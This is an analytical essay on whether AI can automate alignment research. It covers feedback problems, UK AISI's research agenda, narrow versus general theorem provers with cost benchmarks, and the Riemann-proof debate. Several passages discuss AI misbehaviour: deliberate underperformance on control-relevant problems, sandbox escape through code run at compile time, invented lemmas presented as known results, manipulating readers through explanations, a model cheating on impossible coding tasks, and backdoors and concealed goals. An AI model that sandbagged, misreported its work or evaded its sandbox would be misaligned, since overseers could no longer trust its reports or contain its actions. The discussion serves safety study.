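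Alignment research may have no source of feedback between deploying a superintelligent system to see what it does and training AI systems on people's opinions of safety research, which would reward research for looking good. AI systems would improve faster at work that has better feedback, so alignment could fall behind even if it is solvable.

How serious this is depends partly on how much each generation of AI systems differs from the last. If the differences stay small, tests on today's systems are good evidence about tomorrow's, and one reader finds this encouraging because progress so far has been rapid but continuous. Another suggested dividing the check among specialists, with mathematicians checking the mathematics and engineers checking the system's design, but "wouldn't bet the world on it". The specialists might all be right about their own parts without anyone having checked that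 the parts fit together.

A formal proof avoids the trade-off, because people can check it without running the system. A proof that a guard program enforces a spending limit is just as safe to check when the agent it restricts is dangerous. Formal methods would be especially valuable where trial and error is too risky, if people could state what they wanted to prove.

### How people evaluate research

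The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can tell whether it is good.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical measure | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, sometimes mathematics | Studying how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones |
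| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Making a central concept precise |

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be tested, not on how original it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with mathematics and experiments. Writing a definition of honesty does count, even though a proof assistant could check any theorem that followed from it. A formalization can therefore be harder to evaluate than a solution to the formalized problem.

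Carlsmith proposes automating the first two kinds of research and using the results to improve the third. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on methods such as debate, find which ones help people judge difficult arguments, and apply the best to conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he expects that going from there to safe superintelligence will take some untestable conceptual work, and he accepts that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research.

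One critic thinks the division makes normal science look too easy. The critic had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb some neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both figures, so someone had to think of an explanation for the difference before anyone could test it. The critic's explanation was that one experiment had measured something else, probably the time the chemical takes to clear the gap between two cells.

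Carlsmith replied that once an AI system suggests such an explanation, people can usually test it. The critic answered that the problem is the suggestions the system doesn't make. An expert can look for a particular flaw that the system reports in a paper, but has nothing to check if the system reports none. This is a good objection, and it also applies to using program search to look for failures. Carlsmith's best answer is that research on capabilities and medicine has the same problem, so companies have strong reasons to work on it.

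### Breaking fuzzy tasks into checkable ones

A natural way to handle a fuzzy task is to divide it. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people, find a method that removes the deception, and want to know whether the result is evidence that a large new model is safe. An AI system could check whether the code did what the paper describes and whether the result holds in a repeat experiment. The remaining question is whether the small model resembles the large one in the ways that matter. Dividing the task helps if this question is easier to judge than the original, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment.

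Combining the answers is also a problem. In a debate over a deductive argument, one false step is enough to defeat the conclusion, but a safety assessment combines many related probabilities. Safety engineers have proposed recording how these probabilities are related in diagrams called Bayesian belief networks. The networks make the calculation explicit, but someone still has to decide which pieces of evidence depend on each other and by how much.

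Developers could also train an AI system on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training is only as good as the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the system may become very good at predicting something else.

Their suggestions for future research would temporarily provide known answers for scoring some fuzzy tasks. Researchers could choose questions that only specialists can answer, then measure whether a method of oversight leads non-specialists to the right answer. They could give an agent the early notes from a finished project whose results came out after the agent's training, and compare its conclusions with the real ones. Or an agent could replace a large body of research with a few new results, and be scored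 on how well a second agent can use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. A search could improve all of these scores, but the last one rewards agreement with the original papers even if they are wrong.

A reader who tests robots and similar systems offered a more practical version of the same idea. Engineers in that field list the features of a situation that might matter, such as weather and road type, and measure which combinations they have tested. Ten features with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, which a computer can work through. When a test reveals a failure, the engineers add a permanent check for it. The method can't reveal a feature that nobody has thought of, although looking for missing features is part of the process. It also fails if a system behaves differently because it is being tested, and the reader suggested that the truly fuzzy part of the problem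 may be concentrated there.

These replies reduce the part of alignment that can't be checked, but they all still depend on a judgement that a test measures the right thing. They therefore weaken the argument of Bowkis and colleagues without refuting it.

### Sorting a real research agenda

The Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI runs, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* gives a more concrete picture because it lists actual research problems, in eleven areas. UK AISI chose areas that it thinks others underrate, and it gives more detail on its own past interests, especially debate, so the number of areas in a group can't serve as an estimate of the share of alignment that can be formalized.

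UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical and does not group them by how people could check an answer. The sorting below is this report's judgement. It places each area by what its main questions require, although most areas contain more than one kind of question.

| Research area | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | Precise statement, trusted checker | Main questions call for proofs about what AI systems can hide |
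| Computational complexity theory | Precise statement, trusted checker | Several questions concern bounds in existing theorems |
| Learning theory | Score that stands in for the goal | People can test predictions about training on today's models, but want them to hold for later ones |
| Probabilistic methods | Score that stands in for the goal | Sampling can check estimates of fairly rare events, but not of the rarest |
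| Reinforcement learning | Score that stands in for the goal | Researchers measure whether a method removes faults that they planted |
| Interpretability | Score that stands in for the goal | Researchers can test a lie detector only on lies they already know about |
| Cognitive science | Score that stands in for the goal | Experiments use questions with known answers in place of questions without them |
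| Post-training and elicitation | Score that stands in for the goal | Test results measure behaviour in the test, not everywhere else |
| AI control | Score that stands in for the goal | A practice attacker stands in for a real misaligned system |
| Economic theory and game theory | No agreed statement | Many questions are about which model of AI behaviour to use |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | No agreed statement | The task is to decide what a score should measure |

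Program search could therefore contribute to more of these areas than proof search, but mostly by improving scores on a proxy for the goal. It would also be slow in cognitive science, where every score requires an experiment with people.

A proof assistant could already help with some questions in the two areas in the first group. One in UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* concerns backdoors, hidden changes that make an AI system behave differently when it receives a trigger. The question is whether there is a natural class of functions that people can efficiently defend against backdoors but can't efficiently learn from examples. Both properties have mathematical definitions, so Lean could check a proof about a proposed class, though people would still have to judge whether the class is natural.

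At least three of the ten questions about debate in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* are about whether an existing theorem can be improved, such as whether one of the debaters needs exponential time. Other questions in the same area have no settled definition. For example, UK AISI wants to know what it means for two pieces of evidence to be independent, the problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

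It also calls for a formal definition of honesty and offers a first guess: roughly, a system is honest if no small program of a certain kind can do much better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The definition assumes that if a small program could easily spot the wrong answers, the system could have spotted them too. This is far better than the definition in the earlier Lean example, which every system met, because a system that often gives obviously wrong answers would fail. But a system could still pass while telling lies too complicated for any small program to detect.

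The placement of economic theory and game theory is the least obvious, because the subject is highly mathematical. Its open problems about programs that read each other's code are precise enough for the first group. However, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* also covers the questions of how to represent one AI system being more intelligent than another, and which rule to use for predicting what AI systems will do when they can make binding commitments. If researchers agreed on the rules, much of this area would move to the first group.

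The largest group also has unsettled definitions. A lie detector can do well on known lies for the wrong reason. UK AISI's *Interpretability* raises the possibility that a detector meant to find what a model believes has instead found what the model thinks the user believes. Testing for misalignment by putting a model under pressure presents a similar difficulty. Almost any model will misbehave under enough pressure, and UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* raises the question of at what point a test stops revealing the model's own tendencies. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes the open problem of finding a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal of its own. Researchers could look for such a sign in models they had trained to conceal goals, but would then have to decide whether it means the same thing in other models.

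A single project can belong to all three groups. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a new training algorithm that Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing at Stanford. Its designers intend its behaviour to follow a known probability distribution, and mathematicians can try to prove that it does, under stated assumptions. Researchers have to measure whether it trains a language model faster. They also want to know whether they can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions, and for that they need a way to recognise an aligned solution.

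## Whether the systems that succeeded were narrow

A precisely stated alignment problem is of little use if the only AI systems that can solve it are too dangerous to run, so some researchers hope that narrow systems could search for solutions. A system can be narrow in what it knows, as a prover would be if it were trained on no text about people, or in what it can do, as a general language model is when a fixed program lets it edit only one proof.

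### The case for a narrow prover

The earlier proposal to train a model only on random formal statements would restrict the model's knowledge the most. People would supply every definition, tracing a concept such as the gradient back through limits and the real numbers to set theory.

Such a model would have almost no reason to learn about its users. Training rewards it for proofs, and guessing who asked a question, or why, doesn't help it find a proof. Researchers could keep adjusting their questions until the answers became useful, with little risk that the model was steering them. One suggested adjustment is to train a version with a tenth of the parameters and ignore any theorem that the smaller version can also prove. The output would need more care than the model, so people would read any AI designs it produced but keep no software that could run them.

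Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, argued for a project of this kind after AlphaProof's olympiad result. Kosoy thought that good enough proof assistants could speed up agent foundations enough to make the difference between success and failure, and that the benefit would grow as AI became more dangerous, because the same progress would improve the provers. But Kosoy noted that much of agent foundations is a search for the right formalization, and that proving theorems is only one part of the research cycle, though a critical one. Kosoy was also arguing only for a hypothetical safety-minded project that would not leak dangerous knowledge or use its tools for other purposes. Kosoy did not consider Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, a responsible actor.

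Some people hope that an AI model that does mathematics could help with the definitions too. A person who has proved many theorems can sometimes tell which conjectures and definitions are worth writing down, and a language model might learn to do the same. Kosoy doubted that AI would be much help with research ideas but expected it to be useful for reviewing literature. Helping with definitions also conflicts with keeping the model narrow, because a model with no information about people can judge whether a definition of honesty leads to interesting theorems, but not whether it describes honesty.

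Kosoy's critics worried mainly that methods for training provers could also make general models better at reasoning, and so bring dangerous systems sooner, even if the theorems themselves might do little to make AI more capable. One reader doubted that the methods would transfer far, because few subjects outside mathematics offer unlimited problems that a machine can check. A critic guessed that a capable enough model could grade the steps of other kinds of reasoning instead. Kosoy thought a responsible project could keep its methods secret and give access only to selected people. One reply was that the work might need enormous amounts of computing, which is hard to get outside a large company, and that the ideas would probably spread inside one.

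General models have since become much better at proving theorems, as the critics feared, though it is hard to tell how much of this came from research on provers. A prover can also affect other work directly. Tsoukalas and colleagues let their agent choose the learning schedule of an optimisation algorithm while it searched for a proof about the algorithm. The agent found a new schedule and proved a faster convergence rate than earlier work had established. This result may never improve a language model, but a safety-minded project would have to decide whether to publish results like it.

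### What each system knew and could do

The successful systems differ greatly in both kinds of narrowness. The table starts with the narrowest.

| System | Source of its knowledge | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Code, mathematical text, human Lean proofs and its own successes | Choose the next tactic in a Lean proof |
| AlphaEvolve | A general language model's training | Rewrite a program, which an evaluator then runs |
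| AlphaProof Nexus | A general language model's training, plus AlphaProof | Edit marked parts of a Lean file, compile it and call AlphaProof |
| Natural-latents proofs | General language models' training | Write definitions and proofs in Lean, in whatever set-up the user chose |
| Riemann proof | A general language model's training | Develop a proof over months of work with a mathematician |

Even AlphaProof encodes more knowledge than the proposed logic-only prover would, because it was first trained on human-written text. However, its actions are very limited, since its network can only suggest tactics and estimate the proof's length.

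In AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus, the language model has general knowledge, and the program around it limits what it can do. An AlphaProof Nexus user gives the agent a Lean file with markers around the parts it may change. Some enclose space for new definitions, lemmas and proof steps, and others enclose a value the agent may choose, such as whether the answer to a question is true or false. At the end, a validator checks that the proof compiles and that the agent hasn't changed the problem in an unsafe way. In the Erdős test, the search stopped after 3,000 episodes if it had found no proof.

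For natural latents, the task was narrow, but the models weren't, and people decided what to try next.

Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis used the most general system. In the August attempt, which improved the lower bound, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Anthropic reports that Claude also volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

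The November proof involved more human guidance. Konstantin Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, that it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding Claude, unlike other recent results. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit for the last stage, saying it "far outpaced me" there. The proof is therefore not a clear example of an AI working alone, although the AI was certainly not narrow.

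### Whether narrow provers are strong enough

AlphaProof solved none of the nine Erdős problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in a simple loop. But AlphaProof's network has only 3 billion parameters, and Gemini was one of the leading general models. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that when they planned their study, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. They credit the later success to better language models and to Lean's error messages, which keep a model's reasoning on track.

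Specialised training helps when the models are otherwise similar. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models of the same size that used a similar amount of text per problem. The specialised one, Prover-V2, succeeded four times as often as the general one, R1. In *MathAdv* (2026), a test of proving in Lean, another DeepSeek model proved 1.25% of the problems before specialised training and 11.25% after. Adding tree search raised this to 16.56%.

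A strong general model in a loop can outweigh this advantage. The agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* far outperformed every specialised prover in its comparison at the same average number of tokens per problem, though larger models usually cost more per token. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* had already argued in July 2025 that a general model with a good loop could replace specialised training. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) turns a general model into a competitive prover without further training.

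Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) reports prices as well as scores. It has 100 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, which experts translated into Lean by hand. These are some of the results from October:

| System | Type | Problems proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.56 |
| AlephProver | Built for formal mathematics | 100% | $9.35 |
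| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 99% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 99% | $0.78 |
| Aristotle | Built for formal mathematics | 86% | Not recorded |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | General | 26% | $0.78 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched AlephProver for about a seventeenth of the price. Some of the differences in test conditions favoured the specialised systems. AlephProver and Aristotle could write separate helper lemmas, while the general models had to fit everything into one proof. Aristotle could also search the web, which the general models couldn't do. But AlephProver's price is what its developer charged for the service, which may be more than the computing cost.

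General models improved fast. The newer of the two Gemini models proved almost four times as many problems as the older one for the same money. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved the nine Erdős problems, with a much larger budget, so a low score on this test doesn't mean that a model can't do hard mathematics. Each model had only 40 turns, and some rarely submitted a proof before running out. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored only 16%.

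The best recent evidence for specialised provers comes from Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026), which describes a model that uses only 6 billion parameters at a time. The company tested it on real changes to a large human project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. With one attempt at each task, the model scored 21.9 for a total of $18, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 for $1,650.

Because Lean can identify a correct proof, a cheap model can make up for some of its weakness by trying repeatedly. Leanstral's score rose from 21.9 with one attempt to 26.3 with two and 31.9 with sixteen. If every attempt had an independent 21.9% chance of success, two attempts would have raised the score to 39. The gain was much smaller because the model mostly failed again on tasks it had already failed.

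Further training helped more. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that eight attempts with the new version scored 43.2, beating Opus 4.6 at a seventh of the cost. Leanstral 1.5 also proved 587 of 672 Putnam problems for about $4 each. However, Mistral AI ran these comparisons itself, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Mistral AI scheduled the new version's deprecation for 29 September 2026, less than three months after its release, although anyone can still run a downloaded copy.

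Specialised provers are therefore strong enough for a lot of routine work, which could include proving many of the formulas needed to verify a sandbox. They are weaker where someone must first work out what to prove. In one experiment, Leanstral 1.5 read code from 57 software projects, guessed what the code was meant to do and tried to prove that it did so. It flagged 47 violations, but only 11 pointed to real bugs.

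For open conjectures in agent foundations, the successes so far come from general models. This doesn't prove that a prover needs to know about people, because these models haven't been compared with a prover as large as a leading general model but trained only on mathematics. Such a prover would probably need to learn from the mathematical literature as well as from definitions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, described the argument for the Riemann hypothesis as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model that had seen only random formal statements would have to rediscover the parts of that work it needed. But number theory contains very little about human psychology, so a large prover could in principle know number theory without knowing about people.

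Companies have little commercial reason to build a narrow system when the general models they already sell can do the same work. ARIA made a similar judgement when it dropped its plan for specialised machine learning.

### Whether a fixed loop makes a general model safe

If only general models are strong enough, researchers can still restrict what those models do, and this doesn't have to make the search more expensive. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compared four systems using the same language model, though on only one problem. A structured loop called CoCo-Prover found a proof for $2.36. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which chose its own steps, found a similar proof for $8.67, of which $6.67 went on repeatedly rereading its own growing record. A simpler loop spent $5.48 and failed because it tried to write the whole proof again each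 time.

A loop like AlphaProof Nexus prevents many kinds of harm. If the software enforces its rules, the model can't send emails, make purchases or quietly replace the theorem with an easier one.

A model that can submit any Lean file can also run programs, because a Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation. The loop therefore needs a secure sandbox as well as a good checker. A long series of successful proofs is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because those runs may not have included any attempt to escape it.

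The model in the loop also still knows about people, and people read what it writes. In AlphaProof Nexus, the model explains its plan in ordinary language. Mathematicians told Tsoukalas and colleagues that even failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. But Lean doesn't check these explanations, so they could also mislead mathematicians, as when the agent presented invented lemmas as known results. A model could manipulate its readers through these explanations without breaking any rule of the loop, so Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for systems that don't model humans still applies.

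A loop can't detect deliberate failure either. Lean reports that a proof is missing, but not whether the model couldn't find one or chose not to. For a single theorem, this may only waste money. If a model failed selectively on problems that would help people control AI, researchers might wrongly conclude that those problems were too hard.

A system's purpose is also a poor guide to what it can do. Aristotle, which was built only for mathematics, searched the web on 60 of the 100 ProofBench problems, and Vals AI found no setting to turn this off. The general models in the same ProofBench table had no internet access and could only search Lean's library, run Lean code and submit a proof. Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 to edit files and run commands like a human developer. Anyone who wants a narrow system for safety has to check each system's permissions.

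### What the Riemann proof means for alignment

The Riemann proof started a debate about whether general models with more freedom are already safe enough to do alignment research. Williams suggests in the subtitle of an article about the proof that it may be a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The argument for alarm is that models capable of such advances in mathematics will soon make them in AI research too. AI would then improve very quickly, and current alignment methods would probably fail.

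Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that progress will be fast but disagrees that the proof makes catastrophe more likely. Snider's main point is that AI systems became superhuman at research before they had broad autonomy in the real world. The usual objection to automating alignment research is that any AI smart enough to do it would be too dangerous to trust with it. Snider takes the proof as evidence that there is a period in which AI is smart enough but not yet too dangerous.

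A commenter, jonathanbreitg, asked how research differs from broad autonomy, apart from the absence of robots. The question is fair, because a model that directs dozens of subagents and runs thousands of commands already has many of the skills it would need to act independently on the internet. The proof shows that Claude used such skills for a mathematician's goal, but one success can't show what it would do with a different goal or fewer restrictions.

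Snider also cites Claude's behaviour. Claude could have said the problem was too hard, and Alpöge probably wouldn't have noticed, but it kept working. As far as anyone has reported, it also didn't break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider expects that security measures introduced after an earlier incident at the AI company Hugging Face would have stopped such an attempt, so this part of the argument relies on the safeguards as well as on Claude.

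The first point also counts against Snider. If Claude could have given up on the Riemann hypothesis without anyone noticing, it could do the same on an alignment problem. People know it persisted here only because it succeeded. Other tests were less reassuring. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 often tried to cheat when given impossible coding tasks.

Snider hopes that an AI able to work through 175,000 Lean files could also work through the billions of features inside a neural network. However, Lean was central to the success. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. An equally strange explanation of a neural network would have no Lean version to support it, except for the few properties that researchers can state and prove.

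People are now using general models to make the proof understandable. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Rubinstein could start from a proof that two kernels had accepted, whereas researchers who study a language model have no verified account of it to simplify.

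Another commenter, Random Developer, replied that Snider's good news depends on whether there is anything for automated alignment researchers to find. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If lasting alignment is much harder, or impossible, the same AI would still be very useful for building more powerful AI, and alignment would fall further behind. Random Developer suspects that only a weak kind of alignment exists, which would fail the first time a superintelligence had a strong reason to defeat it, but admits this is an intuition, not an argument. Random Developer also expects that if an automated researcher reported that the alignment people need isn't possible, people would just tell it to try harder.

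The Riemann proof can't settle this disagreement, because the Riemann hypothesis already had an exact statement. Provable safeguards such as the spending guard can't settle it either, because they don't show that a superintelligence can be made to care about what people want.

Snider and Random Developer agree more about what would help. Snider calls the order of events a lucky coincidence, because AI companies are also training their models for broad autonomy, so the opportunity may not last. Random Developer thinks a well-behaved AI with this much mathematical ability would be most valuable if companies slowed down and put massive resources into alignment.
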